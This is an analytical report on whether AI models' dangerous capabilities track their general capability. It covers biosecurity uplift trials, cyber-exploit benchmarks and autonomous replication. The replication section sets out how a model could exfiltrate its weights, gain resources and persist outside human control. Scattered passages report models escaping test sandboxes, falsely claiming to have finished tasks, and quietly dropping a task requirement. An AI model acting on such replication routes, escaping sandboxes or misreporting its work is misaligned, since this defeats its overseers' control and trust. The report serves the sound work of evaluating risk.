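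Leaving refusals out of the scoring causes a different problem, because the questions a model answers may be easier than those it refuses. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a test about high-concern pathogens, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions. Models also sometimes continue a task after refusing it. On one task in a protein-design exercise, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks, because the "alternative" it offered met some of the criteria.

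A model with an unexpectedly low index score may therefore have less knowledge of biology, perhaps because its developer filtered the subject out of the training data, or it may only refuse questions more often.

SecureBio's two articles about the index don't compare it with a general capability score for the same models. In one, SecureBio compares biological capability with cyber capability and expects biology to follow the same course, but that is a claim about common growth. Because a point on this index may not represent the same gain as a point on the ECI, a comparison would need to use residuals across many models, ideally after removing the effect of refusals.

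### Equal scores and an unequal project

Anthropic's figures allow a comparison of general capability and biology scores for a few models. The company fits its own version of the ECI to internal test results. For its biology tests, it reports the best score among several versions of a model saved during training, including one without safeguards, so refusals should lower the scores less.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
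|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general index (95% interval) | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Designs delivered in a 24-hour project, out of 30 | 17 and 0 (two runs) | 30 (one run) |

Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic describes as substantially weaker than Opus 5 across the board, scored 0.47 on the VCT. The three models therefore rank roughly as their general capability predicts, and the two that tie on the general index nearly tie in virology. On a test of 322 questions, chance in the selection of questions can move a score by about five points either way, so a three-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

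Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also performed about equally on most of Anthropic's other automated biology tests. One was a sequence-design challenge that 57 skilled people had also taken. With two hours, Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5. When both models had 24 hours and could learn from reports on eight earlier attempts, Opus 5 did slightly worse on every measure but one.

The protein-design project was longer and more open-ended. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design, on its own, 30 proteins that would bind to a muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One Opus 5 run dropped the requirement to avoid the related protein and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other Opus 5 run delivered no designs and produced no output for its last eight hours. Anthropic found that Opus 5 repeatedly got stuck checking its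 own work.

Mythos 5 had only one run and Opus 5 had two, which used an early version of the model and had different effort settings. If the two models were equally reliable and only one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic nevertheless cites the project as a reason for judging Mythos 5 the stronger model in this domain. Three runs can't establish that difference, but it is plausible because Mythos 5 also did better on the 24-hour version of the sequence-design challenge.

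If the difference is real, it probably has little to do with biology. Opus 5 knew at least as much virology by the VCT's measure, and a habit of endless checking would hurt it on any long project. The general index missed the problem too. This fits the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis analysis, which put long software and freelance tasks on a different axis from scientific knowledge. A model could therefore follow the general trend on every short biology test and still be much more or less useful for a real project than its scores suggest. (The two models also differ in cyber offense, where Anthropic rates Mythos 5 well ahead at exploiting software flaws.)

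### When people use the models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

The laboratory results are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of 153 people that Musheno cites. Most were undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. They had goals but no instructions, chose materials from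 a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using the models before being assigned to a group. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

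| | Internet only | Internet and models | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on its main measure. Hong and colleagues therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Most likely, the models helped a little. The trial can't rule out a doubling of the success rate, but it makes a fourfold gain like the one on computer-based tasks very unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

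Those models already did better than most virologists on troubleshooting questions, but their high scores didn't make the novices who used them competent in the laboratory. This was partly because the models gave wrong answers. On one task, they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less of the help they were getting, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

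A later trial tested planning rather than laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom did the work at Amazon, asked people to write attack plans in fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. One group used a model from the start, another used only public tools, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

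Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological domain. The experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those written by an expert, but the biology plans didn't improve enough to meet the study's criteria for a material improvement. In the trial of written virus protocols that Musheno cites, by contrast, non-experts gained a great deal from a leading model. The studies used different tasks, models and standards of success, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that even for written work, the size of the benefit depends heavily on what researchers ask people to produce.

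### Hands, materials and judgment

Ho and Berg describe two objections from skeptics who think the main obstacles to an attack are physical. Laboratory work depends on hand skills that people learn only by practice, which neither a multiple-choice test nor a written plan can measure. It also requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the first objection. It doesn't test the second, because the researchers gave the novices a laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker starting from nothing would have to obtain.

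Judgment is another obstacle, because a long project requires deciding which results to trust, when to stop checking and when to change course. The two failed Opus 5 runs are a small example of a model having the knowledge but lacking the judgment. Anthropic cites this kind of weakness as a reason to believe Opus 5 can't replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon.

Ho and Berg accept some of this, but they think it may overstate the importance of hand skills, which virologists don't seem to rank far above the other obstacles. Many people also already have laboratory access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that people with university-level training may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial of novices understates the help a more plausible attacker would get. Hong and colleagues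 found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more, but they tested this only on the cell-growing task, and 84% of their participants were in the bottom third of the experience scale.

Some evidence also supports Li and colleagues' reply that automation and outsourcing may ease the physical bottleneck. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the programs for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts. A person still loaded the robot, told the model where everything was and passed on any error messages. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two outside companies made and tested proteins designed by Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The designs bound to 14 of the 15 targets. Both experiments involved benign work and cooperative people, so they don't show that an attacker could do the same. But they make it risky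 to assume that hand skills will remain as large an obstacle as they were for the novices in 2025.

A large gain in laboratory success might lead to a smaller increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it suggests that even people who take the risk seriously expect other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

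### Which parts follow general capability

There is good evidence that factual knowledge tracks general capability when models differ greatly in strength. WMDP scores rise with general capability, and Jin and colleagues found the same rise in chemical and biological knowledge within every model family they tested. VCT scores probably follow the same pattern, since the best have come from leading general-purpose models. Anthropic says it didn't choose Opus 5's training to favor cybersecurity, a related domain, but it doesn't say the same about biology, so we can't tell how much of the rise developers could have avoided.

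Performance on short computational tasks also seems to improve with general capability, but individual models can be strong on one task and weak on another. A general capability score would therefore be a poor way to decide which of this year's models is best at a particular step.

The tests can't establish whether practical help to a would-be attacker increases with general capability. Researchers would need to repeat the same laboratory trial with models of clearly different strength and see whether people's success rose with the models' general scores. Hong and colleagues gave one group several leading models from the same few months, so their trial effectively covered only one level of general capability. Those models are now more than a year old.

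## Cyber offense

Tests of cyber offense can come closer to the real activity than tests of biology. A model can attack an isolated copy of real software, and a program can check whether the attack worked, so researchers don't have to infer practical ability from written answers. The results suggest that two models with the same general capability score can perform equally well in one part of an attack but differ widely in another.

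### Three skills and their tests

Finding a vulnerability means spotting a software flaw that an attacker could use. Writing an exploit means writing code that uses a known flaw to make the software do something its owner would not allow. In a multi-step network attack, the attacker takes many actions across several computers to reach a chosen target.

| Skill | Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
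| Finding flaws | OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw in open-source software, without hints, and start to exploit it (about 830 targets) | Five grades from 0.2 to 1; any score above 0 means the model found a flaw |
| Writing exploits | ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Milestones reached, out of 16, and complete exploits |
| Writing exploits | Firefox 147 | Choose among known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and build an exploit from one | 0, 0.5 for partial control, 1 for a working exploit |
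| Writing exploits | ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in widely used software, with two or six hours for each | Exploits that retrieve a hidden secret |
| Network attacks | UK AISI cyber ranges | Work through a simulated network to a set goal | Steps completed and attempts finished |
| Network attacks | CyScenarioBench | Carry out a multi-stage operation modeled on real incidents | Share of challenges completed |

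UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic developed the OSS-Fuzz test on its own and the Firefox test with Mozilla, which makes the browser.

Some of these tests measure less than their names suggest. Anthropic treats the rate of partial success on the Firefox test as a sign of skill at finding flaws, but the test supplies the crashes, so the model only has to recognize which ones are useful. On ExploitGym, the model being tested also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw. The UK AISI ranges are small networks with no active defenders, and the model starts with a foothold and a goal. By contrast, CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, includes simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attack. Its scenarios are new and private, so a model can't have memorized them.

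### Mythos Preview's lead

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to trusted organizations because of its cyber skill. Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, the Cyber ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend that cyber scores had followed since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

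The skeptics had some support from UK AISI's expert-level tasks, of which GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks in the original comparisons were also nearly saturated, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

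The index mostly measures exploit writing. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the UK AISI ranges and a test in which models try to exploit flaws in programs that handle cryptocurrency. The seven-month figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model finds flaws in ordinary source code.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and searching much more could turn up many more flaws even with an older model. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in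 a large program. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real.

Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious. This comes partly from its ability to write exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

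### When a lead is a residual

A model that is ahead of the trend in cyber offense might be ahead in everything, so its lead doesn't show that cyber skill has diverged from general capability.

Suppose that general scores and cyber scores both rise in a straight line over time. A model is G months ahead of the general trend and H months ahead of the cyber trend. If cyber skill tracks general capability, the model should be about G months ahead in cyber offense too, so the residual in months is

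residual = H − G

A model that is seven months ahead of both the general capability trend and the cyber offense trend has a residual of zero, while one that is seven months ahead only in cyber offense, and exactly on the general trend, has a residual of seven.

Mythos Preview was also ahead of the general trend. Anthropic's system card describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. After testing several later models, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted its whole general trend line upward in a single step. If the general lead was five months, general capability would explain all but two months of the cyber lead. The interval on the cyber lead alone is 3 to 13 months, which is too wide to distinguish those two months from zero.

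So the seven-month lead is good evidence that exploit skill arrived early, and weak evidence that it arrived independently of everything else.

### Two models with the same general score

A more direct approach is to compare two models with the same general capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, six weeks after Claude Mythos 5, and says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The two models have nearly the same general score (162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5).

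The table also includes Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced. The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed. All these results are with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: top score for exploitation | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
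| ExploitBench: milestones reached | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Much of the improvement in cyber offense comes from general progress. Opus 4.8 completed two exploits on ExploitBench, while its successor completed 99 without any deliberate cyber training. The success rate on Firefox rose sixfold. A developer that avoids cyber training therefore can't assume that its next model will be weak at cyber offense.

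Mythos 5 was still clearly better at finishing exploits. On Firefox, it produced a working exploit in 221 of the 225 attempts in which it made any progress. Opus 5 did so in 131 of 218, and Opus 4.8 in 22 of 172. The general index would have predicted a tie between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

The Firefox gap is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic made five attempts from each of 50 starting points, and attempts from the same starting point probably tend to succeed or fail together. But even if we count each starting point as one attempt, the gap of 36 percentage points is about four times its standard error. The evidence from the other exploit tests is weaker. If the models were equally good, 17 top scores on OSS-Fuzz would split 13 to 4 or more unevenly about one time in twenty. ExploitBench's 410 attempts cover only 41 flaws, so its gap is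 less certain than it would be if each attempt targeted a different flaw.

### Network attacks

The two tests of network attacks disagree about whether Mythos 5 is better. UK AISI tried an early version of Opus 5 on three ranges and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview:

- **The Last Ones**, a simulated attack on a company network. Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts, which UK AISI considered comparable to both Mythos models. In the earlier tests that Digital Watch describes, GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10.
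- **Doing Life**, a similar network with some basic defenses. No model has completed it. Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but it completed fewer steps on average.
- **Cooling Tower**, a simulated industrial control system. Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

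Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is odd, because Mythos 5 is newer and does modestly better on cyber benchmarks overall. The difference may be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 15% would fail all ten attempts about a fifth of the time. Either way, how models rank on one range doesn't reliably predict how they rank on another.

On CyScenarioBench, by contrast, Opus 5 completed 33.7% of challenges and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. This may be partly because the tests demand different things. UK AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model may get far by being methodical, without writing a difficult exploit. CyScenarioBench also penalizes a model for breaking constraints and for failing to recover from its mistakes.

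The CyScenarioBench gap could also be mostly noise, because Anthropic used only nine challenges. When it launched Mythos 5, the company reported scores of 36.7% for that model and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Six weeks later it reported 47.0% and 24.4%, presumably because the selection of challenges or the setup had changed. Mythos 5 led by about 20 points both times, so the ranking seems more dependable than the scores.

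UK AISI judged that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security if it already has access to them. It drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems. Judging by these ranges, network attack skill looks closer to the general trend than exploit writing does.

### Why complete exploits are a steep measure

A model must complete many steps in a row to produce a working exploit, so a small improvement at each step can greatly increase the number of exploits it completes. If an exploit has n steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the exploit with probability pⁿ.

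We can work backwards from the results. Suppose every ExploitBench exploit consisted of 16 equally hard and independent steps:

| | Complete exploits in 410 attempts | Success rate per attempt | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| Opus 5 | 99 | 24.1% | 91.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 132 | 32.2% | 93.2% |

Opus 5 closed about 92% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 when measured per step, compared with 75% when measured by complete exploits.

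Real exploits are less regular than this calculation assumes. Anthropic's account of its ExploitBench results describes "capability cliffs". Every model it tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage, and the stage after that was another cliff. A model may therefore succeed reliably up to a certain stage and then fail almost every time. The calculation still shows why a sudden rise in complete exploits needn't mean that the underlying skill rose suddenly.

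Steepness could also explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 without any residual. Each model's general score has a margin of error of roughly four or five points. If Mythos 5 is a little more capable than its score suggests, that small advantage could produce many more exploits on a steep test.

Anthropic's later estimates count somewhat against this explanation. In September, it recalculated its index using more benchmarks for both models, and Opus 5 was again slightly ahead, at 160.7 to 159.5. The margins of error are still wide, but the best estimate is that Opus 5 is at least as capable overall.

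Opus 5, Mythos 5 and the later Mythos 5.1 all found flaws in 79% to 80% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. Three models rarely score that close together by accident, and the near-tie may partly reflect a ceiling near 80% on this test. If so, one of them could be much better at finding flaws without scoring higher, which makes the near-tie weaker evidence that the models differ only in exploit writing.

### Why this isn't a clean experiment

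Anthropic avoided cyber training for Opus 5, and the model was worse at exploits than another model with the same general score. The lack of cyber training may explain the gap, which SecurityWeek reports Anthropic presents as a deliberate result of that choice.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data, or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Mythos 5 was trained on cyber tasks, if at all. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 may also differ in size. Anthropic pitched Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, but price is only weak evidence of a model's size.

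A larger model could be better at exploits for reasons unrelated to cyber training. It might keep track of more details at once or stay on course better during a long task. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when each had two hours but fell behind when they had six. Similarly, Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in the protein-design project. A weakness on long tasks would show up as a cyber residual even though it isn't specific to cyber offense.

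I doubt this is the full explanation, though, because the UK AISI ranges are also long tasks and Opus 5 did well on them.

The two models may also differ in their willingness to carry out attacks. Anthropic turned off the filters around both models for these tests, but that doesn't remove any reluctance a model learned in training. Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested. Opus 5's strong results in UK AISI's simulated attacks suggest that reluctance had little effect, though it may have kept the model from producing some exploits.

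A clean experiment would train two copies of one pretrained model identically, except that only one would practice on cyber tasks. Any gap between the copies would then be the effect of that practice. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 combines the effect of cyber training, if there was any, with the effects of every other difference between the models.

### What general training includes

UK AISI sees cyberattack skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder. Anthropic likewise attributes any cyber skill Claude Sonnet 5 has to its general capabilities rather than to targeted training.

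Anthropic says it optimized neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 for cyber offense, which makes them useful to compare. Sonnet 5, the less capable of the two, completed no exploits on ExploitBench and 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Opus 5 completed 99 exploits and 33.7% of the challenges. The comparison covers only two models, but the difference is very large, and interpreting it doesn't require guessing how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

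Even general training reflects a developer's choices. Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in agentic coding, computer use and long professional projects. Writing exploits draws on the same abilities, since it involves reading unfamiliar code, running experiments and working out why they failed. A model that made the same gain on the general index by improving in law, medicine and languages might have completed far fewer exploits.

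If that is right, a coding score should predict exploit skill better than a broad average does. A developer could then also limit exploit skill by limiting programming ability, but few would want to, because programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

Skill at building exploits has also appeared in other companies' models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits on its own. Their report came out about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which they describe as the first model with this ability. They work for a competitor of Zhipu AI, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

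This is good evidence of common growth. It is weaker evidence that the skill is a by-product, because a company might have trained its own model for the same tasks after seeing what Mythos Preview could do.

### Trying to lower cyber skill in Opus 4.7

Earlier, while training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had experimented with selectively reducing the model's cyber ability, a more active step than leaving cyber tasks out. In this report's terms, it was trying to create a negative residual.

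A strong effect should have left Opus 4.7 with a normal general score and an unusually low cyber score. The general score was indeed normal, since Anthropic found the model to be on its historical trend line. UK AISI's expert-level tasks give some idea of its cyber skill:

| | Pass rate on expert-level tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

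Opus 4.7 scored 20 points below Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview was far more capable in general, so most or all of that gap could have existed without the experiment. GPT-5.4 is a fairer comparison if its general capability was similar to Opus 4.7's. The four-point gap between them is small enough to come from ordinary differences between developers.

These scores therefore give no sign of a large reduction. They can't rule out a modest one, because no version of Opus 4.7 had the same training without the attempt to reduce its cyber skill. Anthropic's later decisions don't suggest that it relied on the result. It still put cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7 and ranked the model above Sonnet 5 in cyber ability.

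Opus 5 has a much clearer shortfall in exploit writing than Opus 4.7, even though Anthropic says only that it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 in this skill, not that it tried to remove it. But the two cases don't show that leaving out training works better than trying to reduce a skill. Opus 5's shortfall is visible because Mythos 5 has the same general score, and Opus 4.7 had no such model to compare it with.

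### Whether the gap lasted

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, widened the gap in exploit writing:

| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, recalculated | 160.7 | 159.5 | 162.0 |
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: top score for exploitation | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

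Mythos 5.1 scored 1.3 points higher than Opus 5 on the general index, well within the margin of error, but completed more than twice as many exploits on ExploitBench. It did not find flaws at a higher rate than Opus 5. It also completed 90 more exploits than Mythos 5, with a general score about 2.5 points higher. If each exploit is simplified to 16 equal steps, that increase corresponds to a per-step success rate of 96.2%, up from 93.2%. The increase could come from ordinary progress on a test where small gains in ability raise scores sharply, from extra cyber training, or from both.

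Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on most work. The model's system card says it met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. This is what we would expect if cyber capability tracks general capability.

The implications depend on whether Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks. If it left them out, as it did with Opus 5, two more months of general progress made up the whole shortfall, which was therefore only a delay. If it included them, the results are compatible with exploit skill depending partly on what a developer chooses to train. In either case, the Opus line's weakness in exploit writing lasted only from July to September.

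Anthropic has since extended its strictest cyber safeguards to a cheaper line of models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model to have them, and that it beat Anthropic's flagship on a test of agentic coding. The decision to add the safeguards fits the idea that cyber ability closely follows programming ability, though it isn't a measurement of skill.

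In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to escape from test environments (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Only the first change bears on whether dangerous capabilities track general capability, because the tendency to escape is a behavior rather than an ability. The three earlier models scored close together on OSS-Fuzz. A gain on a test with a higher ceiling would support the suspicion that those models had reached the ceiling of OSS-Fuzz, and that their similar scores hid differences in how well they find flaws.

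It is harder to tell from scores alone whether OpenAI's GPT-6 models follow the same pattern. The pass rate on UK AISI's expert tasks rose by 19 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, but that rise could have come from better general training, practice on cyber tasks, or both. Separating these causes would take two models with equal general scores and known differences in cyber training, tested by the same people with safeguards off.

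## Autonomous replication

To replicate autonomously, a model that has broken into a computer must also install working copies of itself and keep them running without human help. Most of this work is ordinary software engineering, so the ability to do it might track general capability more closely than ability in biology does. But the model must complete every step in sequence, and a single failure can end the attempt.

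### Four components

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divides the ability into four components:

- **Obtaining weights:** getting the model's own parameters out of the place where its developer keeps them.
- **Obtaining resources:** acquiring the money or computing power that copies need.
- **Replicating onto compute:** setting up a working copy on a new machine.
- **Persistence:** keeping access to that machine and staying outside human control for a long time.

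The benchmark covers these components with 20 families of tasks. One family tests whether a model can pass the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers. Another tests whether a copy the model has set up can set up a further copy. The tasks run in closed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

The institute tested seven leading models in spring 2025. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9. A model had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success, so these scores are higher than single-attempt success rates would be. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance per attempt will succeed at least once about half the time.

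Models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as a cloud provider's website. They did poorly at setting up a durable deployment from scratch and getting weights past realistic defenses, and all failed the identity check. Some low scores reflected behavior rather than ability. Models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, or identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue.

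The AI Security Institute says that a model that fails some of the benchmark's tasks probably can't replicate, but that passing them all wouldn't prove it can. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try.

### Growth alongside other skills

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 families over a longer period. Other skills that the institute tests rose at the same time:

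| Test | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replication tasks (11 families) | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |

Replication skills and general capability both grew over time, but this is weaker than showing that one tracks the other. The institute doesn't name the models in its charts, so outsiders can't use them to calculate how far each model's replication score differs from what its general capability would predict. By summer 2025, the models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at running copies of themselves and persisting.

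### The time horizon and the general index

The best-known measure of general skill at long tasks is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

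chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(log T − log t)))

Here t is the human working time for a task, T is the model's time horizon, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the model's chance of success is 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but it uses human time in place of an estimated difficulty. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode, mentions a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long, not that the model itself works for five hours.

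Ho and colleagues showed that the time horizon closely follows general scores. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a five-point gain on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

Later trends allow a rough check of that rule. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would imply that the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. METR published its latest estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. This is fairly close to the rate the rule implies.

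*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an even tighter fit, with Anthropic's own version of the index accounting for more than 99% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two measures that both grow over time can fit each other almost perfectly for that reason alone.

The five-point rule probably doesn't hold everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth nearly doubled after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, while the time horizon's growth sped up by only 40% that October. If the time horizon doubled with every five-point gain, both growth rates would have risen by the same proportion. Fithian (2026) offers a possible reason in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the AI than 2-minute tasks.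 Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Individual time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about human working times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure is therefore better for estimating the pace of progress than for comparing two similar models.

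Using outside data, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones on a general index, but up to eight months behind on METR's time-horizon tasks. The institute suggests that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for popular benchmarks, or that the models may struggle more with long tasks. Either way, a general score could overstate how well an open model would replicate.

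### Why replication should follow agentic skill

To replicate, a model has to set up a server, move large files, install software, check that everything works and fix whatever doesn't. Customers pay for these skills, so every developer of coding agents trains for them. In biology, a developer can train a model on more or less virology, and much of the practical knowledge never reaches the internet. Replication has no comparable body of specialist knowledge. In the earlier formula for a domain score, the part of the residual that comes from domain-specific training should therefore be small for replication.

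If this is right, the time horizon should predict replication better than the ECI does, because the ECI also measures mathematics and factual knowledge that replication hardly requires.

Some components fit the argument less well. The identity check in RepliBench depended on image generation because it required a convincing picture of a fabricated document. The institute expected scores to improve with better image generators, which could happen without any change in a model's coding or reasoning. Breaking into a well-defended machine requires the cyber skills discussed in the previous section, and models with equal general scores differed widely in those skills. A model that rents its computing power would need them less.

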